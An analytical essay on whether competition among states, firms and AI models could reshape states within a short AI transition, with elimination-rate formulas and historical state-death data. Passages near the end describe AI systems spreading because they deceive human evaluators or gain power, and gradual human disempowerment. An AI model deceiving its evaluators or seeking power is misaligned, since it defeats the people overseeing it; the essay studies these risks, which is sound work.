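# Selection among states and the speed of an AI transition

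## Selection among states and why its speed matters

Selection among states is the idea that competition changes which kinds of state exist. States organised in some ways are better at winning wars or raising revenue, and over time those kinds of state become common and others become rare. Political scientists took the idea from economists, who had borrowed it from biology, and have mostly used it to explain changes that took centuries, such as the decline of the European city-state.

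Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces them there, without any AI seizing power. They expect rivalry between states to contribute, because a government that insists on human workers, officials and soldiers may be weaker than one that replaces them with machines. If states that keep their citizens powerful are weaker competitors, the question is whether competition will remove them before the transition to AI is over.

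The answer depends on speed and on what counts as the transition. A form of state is a lasting way of organising a state, which rival states may or may not share. The city-state and the mass-conscription state are examples, and a state run mainly by AI would be another. The AI transition is the period from AI's first large effects on state power to the point where AI does most of the work that power depends on.

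### Waltz and the analogy with firms

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neorealism, gave the idea its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He compared states with firms in a market and wrote that badly adapted states "fall by the wayside". A firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt whatever its managers intended, and a state that neglects its security risks decline and destruction.

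*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) traces this reasoning to economists writing around 1950, including Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke. Evidence was growing that managers neither could nor did calculate the most profitable course. Alchian and Enke replied that managers did not have to, because the firms that happened on a profitable policy, perhaps for bad reasons, were the ones that survived. Waltz's version can similarly explain why states behave prudently without assuming that rulers are prudent. In his account, competition eliminates unfit states, and "socialisation" leads the others to imitate successful ones.

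States rarely die, which is a problem for applying selection to them. Waltz noted that they die far less often than firms do, and Rendall observes that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. Waltz answered that in an industry with a few big firms, fortunes rise and fall even when no firm goes bankrupt. Rendall thinks this is a good reply, but he points out that it changes the theory's meaning of fitness from the propensity to survive to something closer to expected influence, which depends on how large a state becomes and how many others copy it. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all survived but dropped out of the contest between great powers. A trait can also spread while the state that first had it loses influence. Nationalism helped revolutionary France conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it, and a nationalistic Germany then eclipsed France.

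Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rivalry between states increased rulers' need for resources to fight wars, which drove them to extract more from their populations. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions that mechanism, arguing that competition within a state already leads rulers to maximise their resources, whatever the threat from abroad.

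In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argues that the sovereign territorial state had competitive advantages over other forms because it combined more rational economic organisation with a greater capacity to wage war. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, Spruyt adds that this form displaced its rivals in Europe and then spread across the world, where states formed on a "highly compressed chronology".

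### Five ways competition can change states

In these accounts, "competition" covers several processes that run at different speeds. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Three rival states, Arden, Boral and Cray, start with equal power. Arden hands most of its administration, industry and defence to AI. Boral keeps people in those jobs, and Cray has not yet decided.

- Selection by elimination is a change in the mix of forms because states of one form cease to exist more often than states of another. Arden conquers Boral, or Boral breaks up under its debts, and there is one human-run state fewer. A single conquest could be bad luck. Elimination becomes selection when, over many states and many years, those like Boral die more often than those like Arden.
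- Unequal growth is a change in the share of world power that each form holds because some states grow faster, though none dies. If Arden's power grows by 10 per cent a year and that of the other two by 2 per cent, Arden goes from a third of the total to slightly more than half in ten years. Boral is still on the map, and richer than it was.
- First-mover advantage is a gain that goes to whoever adopts first and that later adopters cannot fully recover. Boral gives in after three years and installs the same AI systems as Arden, but by then Arden has signed the long contracts for computer chips and its allies run on its software.
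- Emulation is copying a practice that another state has already used with visible success. Cray sees Arden's revenues rise and its army win a border clash, and reorganises itself along Arden's lines.
- Anticipation is changing course because of a competitive result that a state expects and that has not yet happened. Boral's ministers conclude that they will fall behind, and they automate the army while Arden's is still no stronger than their own.

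Only elimination requires a state to cease to exist, which makes it easy to recognise in the record and is also a reason to suspect that it is slow. Boral or Cray can look exactly the same after emulation as after anticipation, but emulation cannot start until another state's success is visible. Anticipation can start as soon as people believe a forecast, so it can be much faster. It can also be a mistake, because Boral's government may give up its dependence on its own citizens to escape a defeat that would never have happened.

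Unequal growth and first-mover advantage are harder to distinguish, because an early adopter will usually show both until Boral adopts too. If the gap came only from Arden's faster growth, it stops widening when the two growth rates meet, and Boral can hope to close it. If Arden has taken something that only one state can take, Boral stays behind even after it adopts.

### States that no longer need their citizens

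The case for worrying about states like Arden starts with why states serve their citizens at all. Elections are the visible reason, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible one may matter more. States need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and they need most of the population to comply without constant force. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its police. Citing Tilly, they attribute public education and wider political rights in part to this need, since a state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had to invest in its people and make concessions to them. On this reading, competition between states used to benefit citizens, and the fear is that AI will make it work against them.

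They describe three ways a state could come to depend less on its people. The first is revenue. If AI systems do most of the work, most taxes will come from their output, and a government loses a strong reason to keep its people educated and productive. The second is force. A government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot antagonise them or their families too much, and any of them may refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks, and could stop an uprising before it became dangerous. The third is law. Officials and judges now apply rules with some discretion, but a legal system that AI drafts and interprets could become too complex for people to use without AI's help. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what the government does.

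The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues use it to illustrate how a state becomes more autonomous from its citizens when it does not need their money. The analogy is partial because people still staff a rentier state's army and ministries. It therefore offers no direct evidence about a state that no longer needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers or officials.

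The paper discusses competition between states only briefly, and it mixes several of the five processes. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation "might find themselves at a significant disadvantage" against those that give more power to AI, and first-mover advantages in military, economic and diplomatic uses add to the pressure to adopt early. The paper also warns that if only some countries accept the cost of limiting AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those where the population is most disempowered. This is unequal growth, because the restrained countries survive but have less influence. The paper's clearest account of anticipation concerns firms and individuals, who stop investing in human skills once they expect machines to take over the tasks. It also describes anticipation among states, which already compete over AI research because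 of its potential benefits.

According to their summary, decision-makers "at all levels" will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." This need not mean that a state disappears, though it sounds like elimination, because the displaced decision-maker can be a minister who loses office or a company that loses its market. The word "eventually" also leaves open how long displacement takes, which matters greatly to the people who live through that period. Two works they draw on leave the timing open too. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) hold that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Allan Dafoe (2015) argues that economic and military competition constrain outcomes at the large scale, even if everyone is free to make non-competitive choices for a time.

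Rendall's theory complicates this picture because selection also operates within states. Voters in liberal states value security and politicians who ignore this lose elections, so domestic competition restrains the expansionism that great-power rivalry rewards. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will make elections matter less, this restraint should weaken just as the pressure from rival states grows. Neither Rendall nor Kulveit and colleagues draw this conclusion, but it follows from combining their claims.

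### The argument from speed

The argument for doubting that elimination could work in time has five steps. No published source appears to make the whole argument, so it is reconstructed here from works with different purposes.

1. Elimination changes the mix of states slowly.
2. The AI transition will be short.
3. Nothing in the transition will speed elimination up enough to make up the difference.
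4. So elimination will not sort states within the transition.
5. So anticipation, emulation and first-mover advantage matter more for what happens to states in that time.

Rendall comes close to accepting step 1. He stresses that few states die nowadays and that far more have been born than have died, but he uses this to explain why great powers are reckless, not how fast the forms of states change.

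The boldest figures supporting step 2 in the literature on disempowerment come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote. Critch (2024) estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate, and forecasts of the transition differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues do not commit to a date. Their argument is about small changes that add up, and it would still hold if the transition took eighty years, whereas step 2 would fail.

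Step 3 is the least secure, and none of these writers defends it. Rendall describes state deaths as coming in waves, with long quiet periods followed by a burst around the Franco-Prussian War or a world war. A low average death rate is therefore a poor guide to a decade that contains a great war, and an AI transition might contain one. Spruyt's remark about compressed chronology outside Europe is another reason not to treat the European pace as a constant, though when a political form spreads by transplanting, elimination may not be the reason it spreads quickly.

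An observation by John Setear, which Rendall quotes, suggests a reply. In the Second World War, Belgium and Norway fell to Germany while Switzerland and Sweden did not. It is hard to believe that the survivors had so much better foreign policies, and geography explains more. A war can destroy many states without selecting among forms if it destroys states of each form at about the same rate. Step 3 would fail only if the transition destroyed more states and did so disproportionately among those that still depend on their citizens. AI might do that if it gave automated armies a large enough edge, but this has to be argued separately from the claim that the period will be violent.

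If the first three steps hold, the fourth follows. But "slow" and "short" are imprecise, and the conclusion requires elimination to take comfortably more years than are available.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because one process being too slow does not show that the others are strong. Perhaps nothing sorts states during the transition, and each ends it with roughly the institutions it had at the start. Waltz's socialisation and Rendall's emphasis on copying support emulation, but Kulveit and colleagues assert first-mover advantage without measuring it. Unequal growth also belongs on the list, since it does not require any state to die. Step 5 is also awkward to combine with step 1, because if elimination is as slow as step 1 claims, governments that automate early for fear of it are partly mistaken. They may still have good reason to fear losing rank.

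All five steps rest on the unstated assumption that what matters is what happens during the transition. Kulveit and colleagues quote a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) that gives a reason for accepting this. He wrote that human values might take a long time to erode, but that near-term choices could still determine whether their erosion becomes inevitable. An outcome that later competition or choice cannot undo is called lock-in. If Boral's citizens lose control of the state in 2035 and can never regain it, it does not help them that states like theirs would otherwise have taken until 2150 to die out. If they can regain it, or if states like Arden prove brittle, slow elimination can continue for another century, and it may not favour the form of state that was ahead when the transition ended.

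## How long elimination needs to change the mix of states

According to step 1 of the argument from speed, elimination changes the mix of states slowly. The pace depends on how often states of each form die. The death rate of a form is the share of its existing states that cease to exist in a year, and the death-rate gap is the death rate of one form minus that of its rival.

### The formula and three cases

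Suppose every state has either form A or form B, and A-states die at a steady rate a and B-states at a steady rate b. After t years, a fraction e^(−at) of the A-states and a fraction e^(−bt) of the B-states are left, so the ratio of A-states to B-states has grown by a factor of e^(st), where s = b − a is the death-rate gap. This growth depends only on the gap, not on the overall death rate. New states don't change it as long as they adopt the two forms in their existing proportions.

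A convenient measure is the time A takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of all states. The ratio of A-states to B-states must grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes ln(81)/s years, or about 4.4/s.

The table applies this to modern states, clans in Highland New Guinea and firms. For modern states it uses a death rate of 0.001 a year, which is about the highest the historical record supports. For clans it uses 10 per cent every 25 years, or about 0.0042 a year, and for firms it uses a round number, 0.1 a year.

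| | Death rate of B, per year | Years for A to go from 10% to 90% if only B dies | If A dies half as often as B | If only B dies and a new A replaces each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern states | 0.001 | 4,400 | 8,800 | 2,200 |
| New Guinea clans | 0.0042 | 1,040 | 2,090 | 520 |
| Firms | 0.1 | 44 | 88 | 22 |

Assuming that only B-states die favours a fast change, because it makes the gap as wide as the death rate allows. The last column goes further and assumes that conquerors set up a state of their own kind on the territory of every state they destroy, so each death also adds an A-state. This halves the time, but for modern states the change would still take more than two thousand years. Over a single decade, with only B-states dying, A's share would rise from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent.

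Starting at 10 per cent also understates how long elimination needs. No state is yet run mainly by AI, so this form of state would have to begin with one country. Going from one state in 195 to 10 per cent takes another 3.1/s years, or about 3,100 years at the modern death rate.

Death rates vary over time, and a great war could raise the gap between them for a while. The change in the mix of states depends on the gap multiplied by the years it lasts. If a ten-year war raised the gap fifty-fold, to 0.05, A-states would go from 50 to 62 per cent of the total. B-states would still make up 38 per cent. Even this shift would require B-states to die far more often than A-states for all ten years.

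### Clan warfare in New Guinea

The best-known attempt to measure elimination among human groups is *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, which Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1995. They wanted to know whether customs that help a group could spread because groups with those customs outlast the others. They used ethnographers' records of violent conflicts between clans in the New Guinea Highlands to see how often a conflict ended a clan, a method described in Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*.

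A clan could end without most of its members dying, because the losers usually fled and joined other clans, often ones where they had relatives. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* gives figures for one well-documented people, the Mae Enga. The anthropologist Mervin Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of their men died of causes related to war, and Soltis and his co-authors calculated from his data that 18 per cent of clans disappeared in a generation of 25 years.

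Later writers report the study's overall result differently. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, give a clan extinction rate of 10 per cent every 25 years, the figure in the table. Turchin gives a range across peoples of 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. If only B-clans die, A would take about 600 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent at the median rate, about 290 years in the most violent case and about 6,800 years in the most peaceful.

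The study's estimate of how long a custom needs to spread in this way is usually given as 500 to 1,000 years, and *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) cites it for "upwards of 500 years". The formula gives that range if 10 to 20 per cent of B-clans die in each generation and no A-clans do. The estimate therefore roughly fits the reported death rates, but it is better read as a minimum than as a forecast. The speed depends on the difference in death rates between clans with a particular custom and clans without it. The study measured how often clans died but could not measure this difference, and Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the winning clans had.

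Elimination can go faster where one side has a large and lasting advantage. Richerson and colleagues give the example of the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what was then southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment from a groom's family to the bride's, helped hold together larger tribes, which could send more men to fight. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and often absorbed the lineages they defeated. This case is close to the last column of the table, with a gap far wider than the New Guinea average.

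Languages are a more striking exception. Zhang and Mace cite linguists' predictions that, at the current rate, 90 per cent of languages will be extinct or moribund by the end of this century. If nine-tenths of languages died within a hundred years, the death rate would be about 0.023 a year, more than twenty times the figure for modern states. But much of this loss comes from people changing what they do, because a language can die out when its speakers raise their children in another one. States can also change form without dying, which is one reason to expect the mix of states to shift faster than their death rate suggests.

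### Telling fitness from luck

With 195 states and a death rate of 0.001 per year, about two states die in ten years on average, with roughly a one in seven chance that none does. So few deaths provide very little evidence about which form is better.

Two deaths are weak evidence about which form of state is weaker, and give little reason to reorganise a government. Suppose that half of all states are A and half are B, and that both states that died in a decade were B-states. If form made no difference, both deaths would be B-states one time in four. If B-states died twice as often as A-states, both would be B-states four times in nine. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should end up 64 per cent confident that B is weaker.

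Five deaths in a row among B-states would be harder to attribute to luck, since that happens by chance only once in 32 times. At the modern rate, though, five deaths take about 26 years. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a twofold difference would take about fifty deaths, or some 250 years. Even this estimate is optimistic because it treats every death as a separate trial, when three neighbours conquered by one state in a single campaign are closer to one observation than to three.

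Drift is biologists' term for the effect of luck on which types survive, and it is strongest when a type is rare. In a standard model of a population with a fixed number of members, each member that dies is replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen member. Suppose the population has 195 members, and one of them is a new type that dies half as often as the old one. The new type takes over only about half the time, because bad luck otherwise removes it before it becomes common. Similarly, a new form of state could be much fitter than the old one and still vanish because the one country that tried it lost a war for unrelated reasons.

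Over thousands of years, this model heavily favours the fitter type, since a type with no advantage would take over only once in 195 tries. A small number of states is therefore no reason to dismiss selection in the long run. But in a transition lasting years or decades, too few states die for the advantage to show.

### When conditions change faster than states die

So far, one form has stayed better than the other for as long as selection needed. The economist Robin Hanson questions that kind of assumption in Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Network Structure*, a post on his blog. He is concerned with norms and markers of status, such as democracy, the rules of just war and ideas of good parenting, which he thinks come mostly from competition between whole cultures. For this process to keep norms well adapted, he argues, four conditions have to hold:

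- there is enough variety among cultures
- selection pressure on cultures is strong enough
- cultures drift slowly enough from within
- the environment changes slowly enough.

States may fail all four. Few states die, so selection pressure is already weak. Hanson thinks that counting cultures is a sloppy way to measure variety, and that what matters is how far people interact with and copy those in their own cluster rather than outsiders. Many kinds of behaviour now cluster on a much larger scale than a few centuries ago, which reduces the number of real alternatives. Likewise, if 195 states take their institutions from three or four models, there are only three or four alternatives for competition to act on.

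States also change form without being conquered, through reform, revolution and imitation. Suppose that one A-state in a hundred turns into a B-state each year, and one B-state in a hundred turns into an A-state, while the death-rate gap is 0.001. A's share then settles at about 51 per cent and never approaches 90 per cent, because changes of form reverse A's gains from elimination about as fast as they occur.

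Groups can change their rules quickly. Smith describes the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, where fishers were exhausting their stocks in the 1970s. After about a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect. No rival village had to die out or serve as a model. Smith uses cases like this to argue against the view that competition between groups explains most human cooperation, since change through conflict would take centuries. A state is much harder to reorganise than a village, but it could take several times as long as Alanya did and still change faster than the five hundred years that change through conflict would take.

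Frequent changes of form can also affect which form of state prevails. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews a result from biology called survival of the flattest. A very successful genetic type can lose to a less successful one if most small mutations ruin the first but not the second. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this. By analogy, a form of state that wins most of its wars but often collapses into another form might lose ground to one that performs less well but lasts longer. Advocates of highly automated government would need to show that such states can last, as well as perform well.

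Hanson's condition about the environment is the most relevant to a fast transition. Suppose conditions favour A for fifty years and then B for the next fifty. With a gap of 0.001, the ratio of A to B rises by 5 per cent and then falls back to where it began. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without lasting change to the mix. At this speed, the mix of states reflects conditions averaged over roughly the past thousand years.

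For several generations, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, states that invested in their workers and soldiers tended to be stronger. If AI reverses that advantage within twenty years, elimination will have barely begun to change the mix of states by then, and the world will still be full of states whose institutions suited the old conditions. This is mildly good news for the people who live in them, since elimination would not quickly remove a state for continuing to depend on its citizens. But it does not protect them if their own government decides to stop depending on them.

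### Firms and AI models as the units

States may be the wrong unit to count. Firms disappear about a hundred times as often as states, and AI models lose their lead faster still. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the median time a model spends at the top of its capabilities index at about seven weeks in 2026. If selection works quickly on the firms and software that a state depends on, it might transform the state long before any rival could eliminate it.

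New Guinea had intense warfare and early agriculture but no large states, so critics often cite it as a counterexample to Turchin's view that warfare is the main driver of the evolution of large states. He answers that the fighting was too small in scale. Clans fought other clans of the same language group and often disappeared. The tribes above them were replaced more slowly, and language groups rarely died out, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. Mountains and dense forest kept the contests local. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a single people could displace others across thousands of kilometres.

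High turnover among small units can therefore leave the larger ones almost untouched. For firms and AI models to reshape states, something has to carry the effect upwards. For firms, that could be tax. Suppose that firms run mostly by AI fail less often than firms that employ many people. As the firms with many employees disappear, the government's revenue comes to depend less on workers and more on machines, even though no minister has chosen this and no rival state has won anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be one of the ways states stop needing their citizens. On the table's figures, the shift would take 44 years if the AI-run firms never failed, or 22 if a new AI-run firm replaced each firm that closed. Elimination among firms could plausibly matter in a transition that lasts decades, but it would still come late in one that lasts ten years.

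Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes the broader case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by natural selection needs variation, some inheritance from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will keep the systems that perform best and build the next ones from them. The systems that spread may be those that automate people's work, deceive others and gain power. This can happen without anyone wanting it, if organisations that refuse such systems fall behind those that accept them.

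Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, earlier argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that people apply the word "evolution" far too freely. Corporations compete and sometimes die, but a corporation's offspring, if it has any, need not resemble it. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied into a new company. Without faithful inheritance over many generations, improvements do not accumulate into the intricate adaptations that living things have.

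*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports a related objection about culture from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Sterelny argues that because people learn from many others and from their surroundings, a cultural trait has no clear parent and forms no distinct lineage for selection to act on.

These objections are strong against the idea that competition will produce a new kind of firm or state step by step. They are weaker against the formula, which covers only sorting among forms that already exist. If firms of type A survive more often and stay type A, their share grows even if no firm has a descendant. Forty-four years of elimination among firms might make one trait more or less common, but it would not produce a series of improvements that each build on the last.

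Yudkowsky's objection is harder to apply to AI models, because developers can copy a model exactly. Successors are different, because developers may train or design them from scratch. Harris tries to work out mathematically what happens when AI systems design their own successors. Biological mutation is a random walk in small, roughly reversible steps, but an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris's model therefore places programs on a branching tree that never returns to an earlier point. The AI systems determine which successors appear, and humans decide how much computing power each one gets to produce its own successors. The model defines "fitness" as this share of computing power.

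Fitness does not have to rise under these rules. For example, if each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness declines to zero. A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants, so a mediocre system can beat an excellent one by designing better successors. Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper bound and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. The second condition provides the faithful inheritance that Yudkowsky found missing in corporations, but whether real developers will meet it is an open question.

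In Harris's model, when one group of programs keeps outgrowing another, its share rises in the same way as A's share of states, except that time is measured in generations. If type A gains 10 per cent more computing power per generation than type B, and both grow steadily, A's share takes about 46 generations to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If A gains 50 per cent more, it takes about 11. If a generation lasts seven weeks, that is about six years in the first case and a year and a half in the second.

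That is fast enough for almost any forecast of the AI transition. But seven weeks is a guess at the length of a generation, because Epoch's figure measures how soon an AI model loses first place, and people may keep using the model for years after that. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any changes they make to their designs in response to one another or to what humans do.

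Even if selection among AI systems works this quickly, it can change a state only if the state adopts the systems it produces. A finance ministry might replace its forecasting software every year, with each version taking over a little more of the officials' work. After ten years the ministry could be running mainly on AI. Competition would have helped to change the form of the state, but this would not be selection by elimination among states, because the state that adopted the software would still exist. Its officials could also have refused any of the purchases.

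The systems that spread fastest may not make a state stronger. Harris finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Allocating computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, could reduce the danger. But governments often have to judge software on things that have no such test, such as the quality of legal advice or of a diplomatic assessment. A ministry that keeps whichever systems most impress its officials could change radically within a few years without getting better at defending the country.

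## How often and how fast states have been eliminated

The death rate of modern states is 0.001 a year only if deaths are limited to the permanent conquest of internationally recognised states. Researchers disagree about which polities count as states and which losses count as deaths, and other definitions give higher rates, some more than ten times as high. In a few short periods, states also disappeared much faster than the long-run averages suggest.

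### Which states and which deaths count

*State Death* (2007), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, was the first systematic study of the subject. Fazal started from the Correlates of War project's list, which political scientists commonly use to decide which countries were sovereign in a given year. In *State Membership in the International System*, she describes searching British and French archives for treaties with polities missing from the list. She added those that had treaties and large enough populations, and gave many states already on the list an earlier starting date.

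*When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, and Fazal uses a similar definition. An occupied country can therefore die and later be restored. By this definition, conquerors eliminated about 50 of 206 states after 1816, but the political scientist Jason Sharman says only 15 of those deaths were permanent.

If 80 states existed in an average year, 50 conquests over 190 years give an annual death rate of roughly 0.0033, and the 15 permanent ones give just under 0.001. Sharman similarly estimates that fewer than one state in a thousand dies each year, compared with more than one in ten American firms. Lake and O'Mahony (2004), in *The Incredible Shrinking State*, count 29 deaths among members of the international system between 1815 and 1998, or about 0.002 a year if we again assume 80 states.

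States also disappear without being conquered. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone, many of them because they became part of Germany or Italy. Losing half in 190 years is a rate of about 0.0036 per year. This is higher than the rate for permanent conquests partly because it leaves out the many states founded since 1945, hardly any of which have disappeared. Even if all of the losses had been among states of one form, a rival form would have needed about 1,200 years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of the total.

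Elimination rates differ most between polities that other states recognised as sovereign and polities they did not. In *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, Strang (1991) finds that recognised states almost never lost their sovereignty between 1415 and 1987, while 263 unrecognised polities became colonies or protectorates. Strang argues that the balance of power cannot easily explain this contrast, and that European states followed different rules towards members of their own community than towards outsiders. Strength probably explains some of it too, since Europeans had less reason to recognise a polity they could easily defeat.

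The Correlates of War list omits many of these outsiders. Griffiths and Butcher (2013) point out in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset* that it required states to have diplomatic relations with Britain and France, which excluded entire systems of states. Their register had 363 states. A second version, introduced in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), has 482 for the period 1816–2016. About 195 states exist today, so more than half of those on the register must have disappeared. If a hundred states existed in an average year, about 1.4 per cent of them died each year. At that rate, a form of state could grow from 10 to 90 per cent of all states in about 300 years if only its rivals died.

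### Whether weaker states die more often

Elimination can favour strong states only if weak ones die more often, but Fazal found that weak or isolated states died no more often than others. The states most at risk were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Her earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (2004), explains that each rival fears the other will take the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. In the late eighteenth century, for example, Prussia, Russia and Austria divided all of Poland between them.

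In *How States Die* (2025), Lemke reaches a similar result with a wider range of cases, including "territorial contenders", which control territory but lack outside recognition. The political scientist Gleditsch gives Somaliland as an example in a note on the book. Lemke finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its chance of dying, and that states which win conflicts do not survive longer. In the chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), he finds that buffer states die more often, partly because they lose more wars. He finds no support for the idea that territorial disputes explain both why a state is a buffer and why it dies.

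These findings are stronger evidence against the idea that elimination favours strong states than a low rate of elimination is. A low rate only makes selection slow, but if strong and weak states are eliminated equally often, elimination will not favour the strong however long it continues. Other states also cannot adopt a safer location as they can adopt a better tax system.

Fazal's data include about fifty conquests, which is probably enough to detect a twofold difference in death rates but might not be enough to detect a smaller one. Strength could also help a state in any given war without making it safer overall. Weak states sometimes survive because a stronger one protects them or because nobody wants their land, and strong states sometimes take risks that destroy them, as Germany and Japan did before the Allies occupied both in 1945. These studies also cover only the differences in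 strength that existed in the past, so they cannot rule out that a much larger advantage would matter.

Older European data do link larger size to survival, but only in wartime. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) combined maps of European borders from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states. Overall, larger states were more likely to disappear than smaller ones, the opposite of what a simple theory of selection predicts. Small states disappeared far more often than large ones during wars, but less often in peacetime. Many states ended for reasons unrelated to war, such as a union of two dynasties. States that had already gained a lot of territory through war were also less likely to disappear, contrary to Lemke's finding for the period since 1810. The difference may be because early modern rulers could annex a defeated neighbour more freely than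 modern governments can.

### The decline in the number of European states

The standard evidence that war eliminated European states is the fall in their number. In 1975, Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 polities in the sixteenth century and about 25 in his own day. He later estimated that there were 200 in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. His later estimates imply that the number fell by about 0.5 per cent a year.

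Scott Abramson's data, which Cederman and colleagues also use, show a much slower decline before the French Revolution. He counts any territory that was free of foreign occupation, could raise taxes and had a single executive. This includes many members of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of mostly German territories, as long as they acted as if they were independent. His total falls only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, less than 0.1 per cent a year. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Abramson concludes that small states continued to thrive in this period and that economic conditions explain the pattern better than changes in warfare do. If his total for 1790 and Tilly's for 1918 are roughly comparable, most of the decline took place in the roughly 130 years between those dates.

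The total number of states can stay nearly stable while many die, if new states replace them. According to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, European states with at least one city survived for less than a century on average, which implies a death rate above 1% a year. Some were political experiments that were eliminated within a year or two. Radical Anabaptists ruled Münster from 1534 until local nobles and the city's prince-bishop crushed them in 1535, and Prussia and Austria destroyed the revolutionary Republic of Liège two years after it was founded in 1789.

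Cederman and colleagues think that counting states gives too much weight to tiny ones. They instead measure territorial concentration, the chance that two randomly chosen points in Europe belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states fell by less than a fifth. Large states must therefore have grown mainly by taking land from states that survived, which is closer to unequal growth than to elimination.

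War accounts for much of this expansion. The researchers classed a gain as war-related if one state took the land from another during or immediately after a war between them. By that test, Prussia grew mostly through war, as did Russia after the mid-sixteenth century. France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war. The Habsburgs acquired many of their lands by marriage and bargaining but fought the Ottomans for territory in the south-east. The test probably understates the role of force, because it counts a province that a ruler gave up under threat as lost peacefully.

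Critics of Tilly put more weight on inheritance. Cederman and colleagues cite work by Gorski and Sharma, who report that the number of dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610. As more families left everything to the eldest son, lands that heirs would once have divided stayed together. Cederman and colleagues accept that inheritance mattered and find little support for a "Darwinian" process in which conquest alone reduced the number of states. They argue that war made the surviving states larger.

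The trend later reversed. Territorial concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, fell to about 0.22 between the world wars and reached 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Europe had last been that fragmented in the early seventeenth century. Lake and O'Mahony find a similar reversal worldwide. The average state nearly doubled in size between 1816 and 1876, then shrank during the twentieth century. *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* attributes the reversal mainly to ethnic nationalism, which broke up states that ruled several peoples. Large multi-ethnic states had gained ground for some four centuries, but conditions turned against them before they had displaced all the others.

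### From empires to nation-states

The nation-state spread much faster than these death rates would suggest. In *From Empire to Nation-State*, Wimmer and Min (2006) divided the world into territories using the borders of 2001 and recorded which form of government controlled each one from 1816 onwards. They define an empire as a bureaucratic state in which a core region dominates its peripheries, one people ranks above others, and the rulers claim a universal mission such as spreading a faith or civilisation. A nation-state, which can be a dictatorship, applies the same rules throughout its territory and governs in the name of a limited community of equal citizens.

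In 1816 empires controlled roughly half of the world's land, and absolute monarchies, tribal confederacies and other forms of government controlled the rest. Only France and Britain were independent nation-states. Empires then expanded, mainly in Africa and Asia, before disappearing during the twentieth century. By 2001 nation-states controlled almost all land.

Nation-states did not spread chiefly by conquering other states. They appeared in six waves, each of which followed the crisis of a major empire:

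- the Spanish empire in the early nineteenth century
- the Ottoman and Habsburg empires after the First World War
- colonial rule in the Middle East and in South and Southeast Asia after the Second World War
- most of the British and French empires around 1960
- the Portuguese empire in the 1970s
- the Soviet Union in the early 1990s.

Other countries, including Japan, Thailand and Switzerland, became nation-states by changing their institutions.

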